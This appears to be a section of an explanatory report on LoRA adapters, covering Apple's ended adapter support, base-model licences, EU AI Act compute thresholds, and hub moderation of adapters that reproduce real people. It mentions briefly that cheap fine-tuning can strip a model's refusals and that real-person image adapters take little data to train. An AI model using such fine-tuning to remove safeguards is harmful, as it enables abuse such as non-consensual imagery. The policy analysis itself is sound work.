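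Each adapter took up about 160 MB and worked with only one version of the system model. Developers kept their adapters on a server, and each user's device downloaded the matching one. Apple's software compared a signature in the adapter with the installed model and did not load the adapter if they differed. This prevented adapters from being loaded onto the wrong base model without warning, which PEFT allows, but developers had to train a new adapter for every new version of the model.

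In June 2026, a developer asked on Apple's forum when Apple would release a toolkit for version 27 of its operating systems. According to the reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, Apple no longer supports adapters as of that version. Existing adapters still work for people who stay on version 26, but developers cannot make one for the new system model, even by retraining.

Apple's *Resources* now points developers to tools for running their own models on the device, and Apple's framework also accepts other companies' models. Developers who switch to an open model gain much more control, because they choose the base model and can keep it unchanged. But a 4-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter model is 4 to 5 GB, almost 30 times the size of an Apple adapter.

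### What a base model's licence requires

Someone who publishes an adapter for an open base model has to consider that model's licence. Meta wrote the Llama 3.1 Community License for its own models, while Qwen3 and Mistral-7B use Apache 2.0, a general software licence.

| | Llama 3.1 licence | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | Anyone, except companies that had more than 700 million monthly users at its release, which need Meta's permission | Anyone |
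| Forbidden uses | Those in Meta's acceptable use policy | None |
| Name of a model trained with it | Must begin with "Llama" if published | No rule, but no right to use the owner's trademarks |
| What to include when redistributing | The licence, a copyright notice and a visible "Built with Llama" | The licence, existing notices and a note of which files have changed |
| Ownership of changes | The person who made them | The person who made them, who can add their own terms |

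A merged model contains the base weights, so these conditions clearly apply to it. An ordinary LoRA file contains only A and B, and people disagree about whether it is a derivative work of the base model. Copyright law generally requires permission to publish a derivative work, such as a translation of a novel.

The argument for treating an adapter as a derivative work of the base model is that training ran every example through that model, and the adapter's weights have no use without it. However, the adapter file copies none of the base weights. Copyright also may not protect the base weights at all, because an automatic process, not a human author, chose their values.

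US courts have reached different outcomes on a similar question about video games. In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), a device that altered games while they ran did not create a derivative work, since it kept no part of them in permanent form. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a collection of new levels for a game did infringe, although the level files contained none of the game's artwork. The court reasoned that the files described new scenes in detail and so continued the game's story. An adapter does not continue a story and seems closer to the device in *Galoob*, but there is no well-known ruling on adapters.

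The question is easier under Apache 2.0 because its definition of derivative works excludes works that "remain separable from" the original, which describes an unmerged adapter well. An author who publishes only the adapter matrices A and B for Qwen3 probably has no obligations under the licence, but still needs to name the base model for users.

With Llama, the dispute matters less than it seems, because the naming rule applies to anyone who uses Llama to train or improve a model that they then distribute, whether or not the result is a derivative work. An adapter's author accepted these terms to get the base model. The author could still argue that an adapter isn't "an AI model", but that argument is weak because people publish adapters on model hubs and load them as models.

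An adapter may also contain more of the base model than its author realizes. As described earlier, PEFT sometimes saves the whole embedding table with the adapter. Someone who shares such an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B publishes about a billion of Meta's weights, many possibly unchanged, and so can't argue that the file copies nothing from the base model.

Newer licences can be broader. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2026, covers its models' weights and "any modified version". It forbids removing safety measures to produce prohibited content, and makes anyone who offers the model through a product responsible for their users' compliance. The company can change the policy at any time, and continued use counts as acceptance. An author who publishes an adapter for one of these models should record which version of the policy was in force.

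### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning that takes.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification that used more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

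An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens shows how far an ordinary adapter is from that line. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two of them compute the output, two trace the error back through the layers, and two work out how to change the weights. The original training therefore took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and one third of this is 2.4 × 10²³. LoRA doesn't need the last two operations for the frozen weights, and its own small matrices add very little. A LoRA run on 10 million tokens takes about

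4 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is 1/750,000 of the threshold. To reach it, the author would have to train the adapter on 7.5 trillion tokens. Whatever the model's size, a LoRA run reaches one third of the original compute only when it uses half as many tokens as the original training.

If the author can't find or estimate the original figure, the European Commission instead uses a fixed threshold of one third of 10²⁵ operations for models classed as posing systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower threshold, 3.3 × 10²², is about 100,000 times the compute of the example run.

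Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate its own attempts. The recipe for Hugging Face's harness adapters, described earlier, uses two GPUs for about 48 hours. Even if each GPU performed 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second without a pause, a generous assumption, the total would be 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, or 5% of the lower fixed threshold.

Someone who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk, the modified model is too, and its provider takes on the additional duties for such models.

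Under the guidelines, the developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository, rather than the hub, is its provider. When a customer tunes a model through an API, control of the weights is an important factor in deciding who modified it under the guidelines, which suggests that OpenAI remains responsible for its tuned models.

#### Present status

The European Commission's *General FAQ* still included the one-third test in April 2026, and the test appears not to have changed since. The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

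That enforcement has begun. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

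Most adapter authors have no provider duties for the model, but they may have others. A company that puts an adapted model into a product can be the provider of an AI system, and AI systems have their own rules, which apply regardless of compute. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that the rules on labelling AI interactions and generated content concern both the models on Hugging Face and the demo applications built on them. An amendment postponed the strictest rules, which cover high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028.

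#### Whether compute is the right test

Compute is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to what an adapter does. A short training run can remove a model's refusals, while a much longer one may only change its writing style. The Commission uses compute on the grounds that a large modification probably changes the model significantly, but a small one can do so too.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an alternative proposal by Hacker and Holweg, which sorts modifications by kind. Minor fine-tuning and system prompts would count as insubstantial. Substantial fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (bypassing a model's safety rules) would count as substantial. The substantial category would include an adapter that removes refusals but takes little compute to train, which the compute test exempts in practice.

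It would also be harder to apply. An author can estimate compute in a minute, but the boundary between "minor" and "substantial" fine-tuning isn't obvious. Hugging Face's harness adapters use reinforcement learning with automatic tests instead of human or AI feedback, so it isn't clear where they would fall. The Commission's test seems better at sparing ordinary authors paperwork but worse at identifying the few adapters regulators might want to know about. The Commission describes its criterion as primarily forward-looking, since few modifications currently meet it, and says its approach may change.

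### Moderation on hubs: adapters of real people

Hubs have had more trouble moderating image adapters that reproduce a real person's appearance than any language-model adapter. Some of these adapters have harmless uses, such as making an actor's own publicity pictures, but people have also used them to make sexual images of others without their consent.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the metadata of models on Civitai and Hugging Face and identified almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. These models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the models, 96% depicted women, and the subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the models' descriptions signalled an intention to make intimate images. Making such an adapter with LoRA took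 as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

The count depends on what uploaders wrote, so it may miss models with disguised names. Downloads also don't show how many people used the models or what they made. But an average of about 430 downloads per model suggests that most users relied on adapters somebody else had trained.

#### Civitai's rules and the payment firms

Civitai used to allow adapters of real people but ban sexual images of them on its site. The ban was hard to make effective because users could download an adapter and make the images at home.

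In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove all models of identifiable people. An update to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) welcomed the decision and expected all 35,000 models in the study to disappear once Civitai carried it out.

Civitai cited new laws as a reason, but payment firms probably mattered too. In the same month, its card payment processor stopped serving it over explicit AI-generated content. Payment firms can pressure a hub more quickly than a court can, because a hub that sells memberships depends on them. But they are not accountable to the people depicted or to the people who make harmless adapters, and their objections may cover far more than non-consensual images.

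#### Current laws

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. UK legislation passed in 2025 makes it an offence to create such an image of an adult or to ask someone else to create one.

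A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act extends its restrictions to non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

These laws mainly target images and the systems that make them. An adapter for someone's face is not itself an intimate image, and it can't produce one without a base model. A person who finds an adapter of their face online may therefore have a clearer legal claim against someone who publishes a picture made with it than against the adapter's author. A hub can fill this gap through its rules, because it can ban the adapter without proving what anyone did with it.

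#### What removal achieves

Removing an adapter from a hub stops new downloads there. It also removes the page that made the adapter easy to find and use, with its preview images, trigger words and settings. It doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

Copies of removed models can also reappear quickly. In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded to Hugging Face thousands of the models removed from Civitai. This is easy because adapters are small. At 150 MB each, 35,000 adapters take up about 5 TB, which fits on one hard drive. The same number of full SDXL checkpoints, at about 6.9 GB each, would take up about 240 TB.

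Moderation can still reduce harm, since many people who would download an adapter won't collect 20 pictures and train one themselves. Demand is also often concentrated on a few adapters. In Kliukovkin's census of language-model adapters, 1% received 30% of the downloads. If image adapters of real people follow a similar pattern, removing the most popular few hundred would affect a large share of users. It would do much less to protect someone whose former partner trains an adapter and never uploads it.

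No one seems to have measured how many fewer images people made after Civitai's ban. We can't infer this from the number of models removed, because the same adapter may be available elsewhere. Researchers could learn more by following a sample of removed adapters across several hubs and recording how many reappear, how soon, and how many downloads the new copies get.

### Does sharing adapters widen control?

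Sharing adapters arguably lets more people change a deployed model. Adapters take much less compute to train and much less space to store than whole models, so a small company or a hobbyist can change a model in ways its developer never planned, and users can switch the change off.

The evidence supports this for models with downloadable weights. Kliukovkin's census found thousands of adapters for just seven base models, although a few prolific authors made many of them. For closed models, the gain was temporary. Adapters that developers trained for Apple's system model added new abilities for only one generation of the operating system, and OpenAI's customers will lose their tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when those models shut down. In both cases the company that controlled the base model made the decision, regardless of the quality of its customers' work.

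The opposing case, which also holds for open models, is that adapters put changes beyond the base developer's reach. Developers of open models can't prevent an adapter from weakening refusals or reproducing someone's face, and they can't recall it afterwards. Licences forbid many such uses, but as described earlier, derivatives on Hugging Face often have more permissive licences than the original terms allow. Terms dropped from a derivative's model card are unlikely to restrain later users.

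Full fine-tuning puts a model as far beyond its developer's control as an adapter does. Banning the exchange of adapters would leave merged checkpoints available and would mostly affect people who can't afford to store or train whole models. The most important decision is whether to release the base weights. Once they are public, separate adapters make both useful and harmful changes easier to produce, copy and restore after removal.

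Keeping the weights private lets the developer stop a harmful change. OpenAI can disable a tuned model for everyone at once, which no developer of an open model can do. It can also disable a harmless tuned model that a customer's business depends on. Customers who need a tuned model to last should therefore choose a base they can store and run themselves, even if a closed model performs somewhat better today.
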